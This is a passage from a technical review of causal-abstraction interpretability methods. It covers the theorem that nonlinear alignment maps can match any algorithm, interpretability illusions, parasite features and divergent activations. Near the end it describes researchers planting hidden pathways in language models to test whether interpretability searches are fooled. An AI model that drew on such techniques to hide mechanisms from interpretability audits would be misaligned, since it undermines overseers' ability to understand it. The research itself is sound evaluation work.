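But the researcher still trains the map, and its success depends on several choices made in advance. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher starts with an algorithm and then searches for somewhere to put it. The researcher also picks the layer, the size of the blocks, the inputs and the kind of map. Matching variables to sets of neurons assumes that each variable has its own neurons, while a rotation assumes that variables lie along directions. Sutter and colleagues compare the choice of map to the dispute over how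 powerful a probe should be, which they say was never resolved.

IIA is usually measured on new pairs of inputs from the same source as the training pairs, so a high score may not carry over to other kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that a variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and that this matters more as search methods become more powerful.

Geiger and colleagues tested how much the search itself can contribute by applying DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which were right only half the time on the pair task. In small networks, no rotation raised the IIA above chance. But when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input, the IIA rose, because the search had many more random directions to choose from. They concluded that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. The results from the small networks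 support this, but those from the large ones suggest that the search can find useful directions even in a network that has learned no algorithm.

A rotation is also a fairly restrictive map. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can produce false matches. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task.

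## Could any algorithm be matched to any network?

Sutter and colleagues put no limit on how complicated an alignment map may be. Take any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that solves it too. They proved that some alignment map then gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. One could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
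2. Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there are activations that make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gets every input right.

Language models easily meet most of these assumptions. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds for transformers with random weights, and the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers trained ones. The third can fail because a language model may have tokens that it can never rank first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

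The fifth assumption limits the theorem most. A network that plays chess doesn't match an algorithm for sorting lists. But once a network gives the right answers, it matches every algorithm that gives those answers, so we learn nothing from a match that we couldn't have learned from the answers.

### How the map does the work

The toy network that stores two bits, a and b, and outputs a is small enough to show how this happens. A roundabout algorithm gives the same output:

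B = "a equals b"

output = "B equals b"

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0, then B is 0. Since b is also 0, the output is 1. Comparing with b twice always gives back a. The network makes no comparisons, so it doesn't run this algorithm.

Now re-describe the hidden layer with two new quantities, e = "a equals b" and r = b. This is a legitimate alignment map because we can always recover the bits: b is r, and a is "e equals r". We match B to e and swap its value:

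| Run | a | b | e | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's e | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm predicts the same change, because "B equals b" is false when B is 1 and b is 0. The algorithm and the network agree for all 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 100%. But the network still only outputs a. The map makes both comparisons, one when it computes e and the other when it converts e and r back into a.

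A rotation with one direction for B can't do this. When the base's b is 0, the algorithm predicts 1 exactly when the source's two bits differ. After the swap, the network's a would be a weighted sum of the source's bits plus a constant, and no weighted sum can separate those cases from the rest. A linear probe failed on "a equals b" for the same reason.

The general proof uses a more extreme map. For one variable at one layer, it works like this:

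1. The activations identify the input. The map turns them into a row of new numbers, chosen so that each number in the row identifies the input by itself, like a serial number.
2. One of these numbers belongs to the variable. To find the variable's value, we look up the input and run the algorithm on it.
3. A swap puts the source's number into the base's row. If the two inputs differ, no ordinary run produces this mixed row, so the map is free to convert it back into any activations we like.
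4. The mixed row identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. We choose activations that make the rest of the network give that output. The third assumption guarantees that they exist.
5. We choose different activations for every mixed row, so the map stays invertible.

If the base and the source are the same input, the row isn't mixed and the original activations come back unchanged. The network must then produce the correct output on its own, which is why the proof needs the fifth assumption. For algorithms with variables at several layers, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, using the spare neurons to preserve the values of earlier variables.

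The map in this proof contains the whole algorithm and a complete description of how the network responds to any activations. Sutter and colleagues compare it to an extreme form of overfitting. The map also needs unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so no single neuron on a real computer could have a different value for every possible text. Larger blocks would help, but the theorem alone doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map for a real network.

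### Matching networks that can't do the task

To find out, Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps built from reversible networks, in which each layer has an exact inverse. The same maps that removed the third-layer drop in IIA on the pair task also reached over 80% IIA at the first layer of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

The researchers then tested language models on a task about names. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should predict "Juana". The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The models were four versions of Pythia, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task.

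Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes. With random weights, the match was perfect every time. After training, it was worse for the two small models, even though they still couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models point in similar directions, which makes the information in them harder to extract.

A network that can't do a task can still get a perfect IIA because the test normally uses two different inputs. Intervening through the map can then set the activations to values that produce the required answer, as in the third and fourth steps of the proof. A researcher can catch this by also using the same input as base and source, which measures the network's ordinary accuracy. But a network that does the task by some other method would still pass this check.

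The complexity of the map was more informative than the IIA. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through training and tried maps of different sizes at its middle layer. The model began to do the task around step 3,000.

| Map | When it matched the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Throughout, even before training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Mostly, with a dip at step 1,000 |
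| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Only later in training |
| Linear | Approximately, at the end of training |

With the linear map, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance, but the results from the largest map alone gave no sign that the model had learned anything.

### A network with a known algorithm

In all these experiments, nobody knew which algorithm the trained network really used. Sutter and colleagues therefore also built networks for which they did know. The input was six objects, and the answer was "yes" if the third and fourth were equal and at least one of the other two pairs, the first and second or the fifth and sixth, was equal too. Two algorithms do this:

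- *And-Or-And* checks whether the first two pairs both match, checks whether the last two pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds.
- *And-Or* checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether at least one outer pair does, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed.

The researchers trained a separate network to use each algorithm. During training, they swapped the values of fixed groups of second-layer neurons between runs and rewarded the network for giving the output that the chosen algorithm predicted. Then they froze each network and searched that layer for both algorithms.

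| Network trained to use | IIA for that algorithm, linear map | IIA for the other, linear map | IIA for both, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| And-Or | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | 1.00 |

This is the most worrying experiment, because these networks do solve the task and the IIA was measured on new inputs. Even so, the researchers couldn't use the nonlinear maps to distinguish the algorithm they had trained into the network from one they hadn't.

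The linear maps did much better, but the test was easy for linear maps because training had put each variable in its own group of neurons. The experiment doesn't show that they would find the right algorithm in a network that stored its variables in a more complicated way.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the nonlinear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network uses but stores nonlinearly, but if we allow any map, we find variables that aren't there. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow between these extremes.

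The severity of the first danger depends on how often networks store variables nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that do this after being trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of the activations encodes a symbol's identity, and their magnitude encodes its position in the sequence. Several variables then share a single line, so no rotation can give each its own direction. But as of 2025, Geiger and his colleagues knew of no one who had found a nonlinearly stored causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

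That record is hard to interpret, because nearly everyone has searched with linear methods. Othello-GPT is a more useful precedent, because its representation of the board looked nonlinear until Nanda labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A failed linear search may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variable. Someone who had switched to a more powerful map instead would probably have got a high IIA for black and white and never discovered "mine" and "yours".

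### Rocks that compute

Philosophers had a similar dispute long before anyone probed a language model. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam held that a physical system runs a program if we can map its physical states to the program's states so that the system's changes follow the program's steps. Putnam himself later argued, in 1988, that such views make computation trivial, as did John Searle in 1992, because almost anything would count as running almost any program under a loose enough mapping.

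Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, and a program passes through states A, B, A and B. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock has followed the program. We chose the labels to fit the program, much as the map in the proof is chosen to make the activations fit.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a program is more than a sequence of states. In his account, each state of a computation has several components, and each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system. These parts must also affect one another as the components do. The labelled rock fails this test because changing one of its parts would not make it continue as the program would after the corresponding change.

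Causal abstraction has requirements of this kind, with a separate block for every variable and a prediction for every swap. The theorem shows that a network can meet them all and still match every algorithm for its task, which is why Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument. Sutter and colleagues don't discuss the philosophers.

Chalmers's reply would still work if the map had to use a network's natural parts. In the toy network, those parts are a and b, and neither stores "a equals b". The false match became possible only when the map replaced them with e and r. But we can't forbid all such replacements, because trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons.

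The theorem is also narrower than the argument about rocks, because it requires a network that already solves the task, while the rock needn't do anything useful. But researchers want to know which method the network uses, and this requirement doesn't settle that.

### Many explanations for one small network

A network may have more than one explanation even if we don't change how we divide it into parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

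The researchers wrote down two algorithms for it. One checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The researchers tried every way of matching the variables to groups of neurons, without any rotation or other re-description. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

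The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from the network. A circuit is a part of a network that still gives the right answers when researchers remove everything else. This network had 85 perfect circuits. The researchers looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

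This number overstates how many really different explanations there are. If a connection doesn't affect the answer, the circuit with it and the circuit without it are still counted as two explanations. But the two algorithms do differ, and both got a perfect score.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation when the researchers started from algorithms, and none did when they started from circuits.

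Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four gates, perhaps because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for a second explanation. Algorithms may therefore be easier to identify in networks that perform many tasks, but these networks are tiny. In a larger one, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

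The paper considers whether we need a single explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Perhaps it is enough for an explanation to predict what a network does and help us control it.

The comparison with physics is too generous because some experiments could distinguish two explanations of a network, while none can distinguish the two versions of mechanics. Suppose one explanation places a variable in one group of neurons, and another places the same variable in a different group in the same layer. Each passes when we swap values in its own group. If we give the two groups conflicting values, the explanations predict different outputs, so at least one must be wrong. IIA measurements normally leave out such tests because they change only the neurons where the explanation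 being tested places its variables.

### Do the maps work on new inputs?

Sutter and colleagues stress that they proved only that a perfect map exists. It may be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples, and it may fail on new ones.

The failed attempt to match the pair-comparing network to the algorithm that copies the first object supports this. With 1,000 training examples, the map reached over 99% IIA on those examples. With 1.28 million, it couldn't get above about 55%, even on its training examples. No two of the 1.28 million inputs gave the same activations, so the information was there, but the map would have had to memorise far too much.

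The distances between activations help to explain why. Among the raw inputs, the smallest distance between two that differed in whether one of the pairs matched was about twice the smallest distance between two that agreed on both pairs. By the third layer, the ratio was about 45. The network had brought together inputs that are equivalent for its task. The theorem holds however small the differences between activations are, but their size matters a great deal when someone has to train the map.

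New names were a harder test for the maps. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the largest Pythia model on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another. With random weights, even complex maps now failed. In the trained model, a nonlinear map still matched the algorithm perfectly, and a linear one did reasonably well. (The paper's discussion describes this as a general failure to carry over to new names, but the detailed results show a failure only for the model with random weights.)

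So testing on new names separated a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't. It's less clear that such tests can separate the right algorithm from a wrong one. In the networks with a known algorithm, the wrong algorithm got near-perfect scores under nonlinear maps, even on inputs that weren't used to train the maps. But those inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs, and nobody has yet reported whether a wrong algorithm would also score well on new names.

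### Is the theorem good news about control?

Geiger, Harding and Icard see a positive side to the theorem. On one influential account of explanation, we explain something by finding what we could change to make it turn out differently. The theorem guarantees that such changes exist for every algorithm that fits the task. They are also modular, meaning we can change one variable without changing the others. We could then steer a network with familiar concepts such as "same shape", however it works internally.

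They concede that the changes may be too complex to compute or carry out. They also describe a circuit that makes many people doubt that control is enough. The circuit does the pair task by computing only whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches. We can still define a variable for the second pair as "the first result equals the final answer", and the algorithm that compares both pairs then fits perfectly.

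But to set the first comparison to "true" and leave the second alone, we have to fix the first result and also replace the rule for the final answer with "the second pair matches". The circuit had no such rule, so we have to add the missing comparison ourselves.

The toy network has the same problem. To set "a equals b" to true, the map copies b into a. This controls the output only because the output is a, and it would have been easier to write the answer there directly. The map already contains the algorithm, so when the network responds as the algorithm predicts, we learn only that we can make the network produce an answer we've chosen.

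Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this isn't all we want from an explanation. If we care only about one precisely defined behaviour, they find it hard to see what more we could ask for. Usually, though, we want to predict what a system will do in situations we haven't tested, and then it matters whether the algorithm's variables are native to how the system works.

### Limiting the map

The most obvious response is to allow fewer maps. One could penalize a map for its complexity, as Voita and Titov do with probes. The results from training suggest this would be informative, since the Pythia model needed simpler and simpler maps as it learned the task. But a simple map can still perform the algorithm's computation itself. The map that computes e from a and b needs only one comparison, yet it creates a perfect match with an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

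Another approach is to look for conditions that single out the right blocks. The theorem by Zaghw and colleagues seems to help, because their two-bit example of a re-description that breaks a match is almost the same as the false match in the toy network.

However, if the theorem gives us a reason not to switch from a and b to e and r when a and b are the right blocks, it gives someone who starts with e and r an equally strong reason not to switch to a and b. Zaghw and colleagues assume that the researcher already has the right blocks and a correct match, and they list finding these as an open problem.

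Their experiment shows what one can do once the blocks are known. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data, using an architecture that matched how they had generated the data. They then translated edits of whole blocks from one network to four others, where the edits had nearly the intended effect. They had planned to translate the edits to ten networks, but excluded six that had reconstructed the data too poorly.

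Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask, without naming an algorithm, whether two networks work in the same way. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the networks work alike, each network's activations should be no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 1 when the networks are indistinguishable in this sense and 0 when they are always distinguishable.

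The researchers tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same program got high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting programs, but only 0.01 for pairs with one sorting program and one counting program. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them.

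This result is encouraging because the researchers knew the right answer and the method mostly found it. But the method still faces the dilemma, because Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, so they too assume that the important differences are linear. For language models, they also need to know which components they can safely change. This requires finding a circuit first, and even the tiny XOR network had 85 circuits.

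For now, allowing only linear maps is probably the most useful restriction. It excludes the false match in the toy network, and it picked out the right algorithm in both networks where researchers knew the answer. But Sutter and colleagues found that even with linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so in those cases the map must have supplied part of the answer.

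## Can an intervention succeed for the wrong reason?

Allowing only linear maps rules out the false match in the toy network, but linear maps can create other false matches. A successful swap has to pick up a difference between two inputs and change something that affects the output. When a network uses a concept, the same part of its activations differs between the inputs and affects the output. But a linear map can also join a direction that differs between the inputs without affecting the output to an unrelated direction that does affect it.

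### An ignored direction and a silent one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a simple case. Suppose a layer's activation along one direction differs between inputs, but no later layer uses it. The activation along a second direction is 0 for every normal input, but would change the output if it took another value.

We can draw this in two dimensions, with the ignored direction on the horizontal axis and the silent one on the vertical axis. Let the base input be at (−1, 0) and the source at (1, 0). If we copy the source's value along the diagonal direction (1/√2, 1/√2), the base moves to

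h′ = (−1, 0) + (2/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, 1)

The vertical coordinate has risen from 0 to 1, so the output changes. Copying either coordinate alone would have no effect on the output. Copying the horizontal coordinate gives (1, 0), which has the same effect on later layers as (−1, 0), and copying the vertical coordinate replaces 0 with 0.

Makelov and colleagues also built a small network with this property. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is always x. The signal normally travels through h₃. The table shows what happens when we run the network on 1 and copy in values from a run on 5.

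| What we copy | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| All of h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the diagonal works as well as copying h₃, although h₁ and h₂ play no part in the normal computation. But the effect disappears if we copy all of h₁ and h₂.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using a name task like the one Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia. A sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave something away, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this information to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these heads but seemed to contribute little.

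They used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in the MLP's hidden neurons, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so its output weights ignore at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations. The researchers then removed the ignored part of each direction and tried again. (For the residual stream, "ignored" means ignored by the three main heads that pick the name.)

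| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The middle column shows the percentage of the model's log-odds preference for the right name that the swap removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and copying the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both tests.

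A direction with a stronger effect could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones. The success of such a direction therefore doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

This may also explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little sign of it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction. Almost none of the effect remained when they removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore.

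### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue mainly that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction can have a large component that the next layer ignores.

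They show this with h₃ in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so h₃'s direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the intended change, so h₃ would look illusory by the test used on GPT-2.

That number depends on the length of the remaining part. If we rescale that part to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the remaining part of the illusory direction also points along (0, 2, 1), so the illusory direction passes too. The test can't distinguish the two in a network with a single output. It should be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

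Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the log-odds measure can show a 50% effect when a probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters. A stronger objection is that, in their work on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The matched algorithm was therefore just "return the source's answer", and nothing showed that the direction would work for other facts.

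The two groups partly disagree about how to describe the same arithmetic. In the small network, let e = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and f = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Then

output = √2e − √2f + h₃ = x − x + x

On this description, the network copies x along e, cancels it along f, and copies it again through h₃. Changing e alone breaks the cancellation. We could say that e carries x, or that h₁ and h₂ carry nothing to the output and we created a signal by changing e without f.

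For GPT-2, the second description seems more plausible. A trained MLP might contain two strong signals that cancel, but it would be strange for random weights to contain them too. Wu and colleagues are right that a direction can be faithful even if the network ignores part of it. The failure of the whole-layer swap is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how we split the direction.

### Parasite features

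In these examples, the direction that steers the output is normally inactive. *Parasite Features* describes a version in which both directions can be active in normal use.

Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Its activation along one direction, n, is −1 when the next verb should be singular and 1 when it should be plural. Suppose we add a neuron g that is −1 after a masculine subject and 1 after a feminine one. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

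Suppose that a researcher tests the absurd algorithm "a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural verb". The base is "The man next to the counter" and the source is "The woman next to the counter". An alignment map can re-describe g and n as g and q, where q = n − g. This map is linear, and we can always recover n by adding g and q. Now we swap g and keep q:

| Run | g | q | n | Verb |
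|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: the man | −1 | 0 | −1 | is |
| Source: the woman | 1 | −2 | −1 | is |
| Base with the source's g | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |

The verb changes as the algorithm predicts, but the model has no connection from gender to verbs. The map introduces one, because changing g while q stays fixed also changes n.

The resulting activations, g = 1 and n = 1, are the same as those the model would produce for "The women next to the counter", so a false match can occur without any unusual activations.

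### When a linear map can make the match

The paper defines two kinds of direction. A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by a feature, so that after centring, every input with the feature lies above a threshold δ_d and every input without it lies below −δ_d. A *steering direction* controls a behaviour. The output shows the behaviour whenever the activations lie above a threshold δ_s along this direction, and the opposite behaviour whenever they lie below −δ_s. A *parasite feature* is a match that joins two such directions when they are causally independent in the network.

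With an invertible linear map, a swap of one quantity has the form

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction along which it writes. To build a parasite, we let r be the discriminative direction and choose w so that each unit of difference along r moves the activations by k along the steering direction. The value of k has to satisfy two conditions.

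*When the inputs differ in the feature, the swap must change the output.* The two inputs are more than 2δ_d apart along the discriminative direction. If m is the farthest that any activation lies from zero along the steering direction, it is enough that

k × 2δ_d > m + δ_s

*When the inputs share the feature, the swap must leave the output alone.* If "spread" is the largest difference between two such inputs along the discriminative direction, and "gap" is the smallest distance from any activation to a steering threshold, it is enough that

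k × spread < gap

A suitable k exists if gap / spread > (m + δ_s) / (2δ_d). For example, if δ_d is 1, the spread is 0.2, m is 1, δ_s is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5, any k between 0.75 and 2.5 works. The two directions also must not be parallel, but they can be unrelated and at right angles.

A rotation has less freedom because r and w must be the same direction. In the gender example, the best rotation moves n only from −1 to 0, which is on the border. The paper proves that rotations can still produce parasites, but the feature has to separate the inputs much more widely, with δ_d greater than m + δ_s. Inputs with the same feature must also vary only a limited amount along the two directions.

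The proofs also seem to need the assumption that the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs. When two inputs share the feature, the proofs show only that the swap leaves the network's answer unchanged, and that answer may have been wrong before the swap. A model that writes "the woman is" violates this assumption. Testing accuracy on ordinary inputs would therefore reveal the problem in the gender example, but not a parasite in a task that the model gets right.

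### Gender and verbs, and carrying the one

The researchers then looked for parasites in real models. Their main maps rotate all the activations and then apply an invertible linear map to just two of the rotated directions. These maps are only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

In pythia-1b, such a map, trained on 400 pairs of sentences, made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with the strongest effect at layer 4. Rotations had a less consistent effect. The map also worked in Qwen2-1.5b, where its best log-odds shift towards the target verb was 2.83, compared with 2.03 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well (2.53 against 2.46), so plain rotations may also find parasites there.

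Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so this result is unlikely to mislead anyone. The second experiment is more worrying because it concerns an algorithm that researchers had proposed. To add 27 and 64, a model might add the ones digits, record that it must carry a one, and use that record to work out the tens digit. If we replace that record with the record from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

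Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of two-digit additions, but earlier work using rotations failed to find the carry variable. Slightly richer maps produced an apparent match, with the best results at layer 20. Someone could easily have reported this as the discovery of the carry variable.

But the researchers could also use the carry to change the answer by 1, 2, or any other number up to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy each time. No sensible addition algorithm adds 3 when there is a one to carry, so the success with 10 isn't good evidence that the model carries the one in this part of its activations.

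They also removed the two directions they had found with the map. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average (± 0.13 points). The model evidently doesn't need these directions to add, though the drop is larger than the usual variation between random pairs. Later layers may have compensated for the loss, as the paper acknowledges. The model may also represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps nonlinearly.

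A third example used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make Llama's verdict on the sentiment depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. On nouns and adjectives the map had never seen, swaps between the two kinds of subject made the target verdict an average of 37 times more likely relative to the other verdict. Testing on new words therefore did not expose this false match, although testing on new names had exposed false matches in a randomly weighted network.

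### Plotting the outputs

Since each map identifies only two directions, the researchers could plot how the model behaves across the plane they span. They picked a point, took a random prompt, moved its activations to that point, and recorded how the output changed. They then marked where the prompts' activations normally lie.

For gender and verb number, the masculine and feminine prompts form two clusters separated along one diagonal. Changing the verb requires moving along the other diagonal, and both clusters lie in the region where nothing changes. The plot for the carry looks the same, with regions on either side where the answer rises or falls by 10.

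The result is different for genuine number agreement. When the researchers trained the same kind of map to let the subject's number control the verb's number, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. Moving from one cluster to the other therefore changes the verb.

We can check this by copying both coordinates instead of one. If the model reads the carry from this plane, its answer to an addition with a carry should change when we replace both coordinates with those from an addition without one. In the plot, the answer doesn't change. The one-coordinate swap works only because it combines one coordinate from the source with one from the base, which puts the activations outside both clusters. Copying all of h₁ and h₂ in the small network, or the whole MLP layer in GPT-2, had exposed the same problem.

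The plot is less conclusive when the two directions are neither parallel nor at right angles. The paper also doesn't formally define causal independence, but it offers two signs of it: the concepts are unrelated, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the output changes. The carry and the tens digit are related, so the case for a parasite there depends on the plot, the ablation and the other numbers that the map could add.

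### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also put a network in a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The paper reports such shifts with three common methods, including a version of DAS.

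Many shifts are harmless. A change along a direction that all later layers ignore can't affect the output. Nor does it matter if we change the size of a value when later layers only use its sign. Other shifts activate parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations feeding three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

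u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. Each class has two normal inputs. To turn B into A, we add the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
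| B, second input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first input, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second input, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first does so through u₃, which no normal input activates. This undermines the claim that the edit reveals how the network normally recognises an "A", though not the claim that the edit can produce one.

Grant and colleagues reduce such shifts by training the map with an added penalty. The penalty pulls the edited activations towards the average of normal activations that have the same values for the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to normal without lowering the IIA. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

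### How often does it happen?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to measure how often searches exploit such pathways. The planted pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved normally, but an intervention could activate them. The researchers switched the pathways off to see which successes had depended on them.

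In one task, models chose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on this task depended mainly on that pathway. The planted pathway was often easier for DAS to use than the model's own mechanism. On subject–verb agreement, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share ranged from under 8% in GPT-2 to as much as 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

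Measuring how far the edited activations were from normal ones did not identify these cases. On the pronoun task, the edited activations were usually closer to normal in false successes than in genuine ones, perhaps because a small push was enough to trigger a planted pathway. Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then checked how much of the effect disappeared. This separated false successes from genuine ones well when individual neurons had left their range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

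In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the direction ordinary DAS had found. In one version of this search, 49 of the 154 successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious.

This is reassuring about one kind of false success, but in the models with planted pathways, the same measure detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that involved only abnormal combinations. It could also miss a parasite like the one in the gender example, where the edited activations are normal for a different sentence.

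### Steering with probe directions

Researchers often steer a model by adding a probe's direction to its activations. *Parasite Features* suggests that the same problem could arise here, but doesn't test this. Suppose a probe for gender has learned the direction (0.8, 0.6) in (g, n), because most of the women in its training sentences were in plural subjects. Adding three times this direction to the activations for "The man next to the counter" moves them from (−1, −1) to (1.4, 0.8), and the verb becomes plural. This change comes entirely from the part of the direction that encodes number, but a researcher might conclude that gender controls the verb.

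A steering result shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model uses the concept the researcher named the direction after. The Othello edits are harder to explain away, because each one had to add and remove the particular moves determined by the rest of the board.

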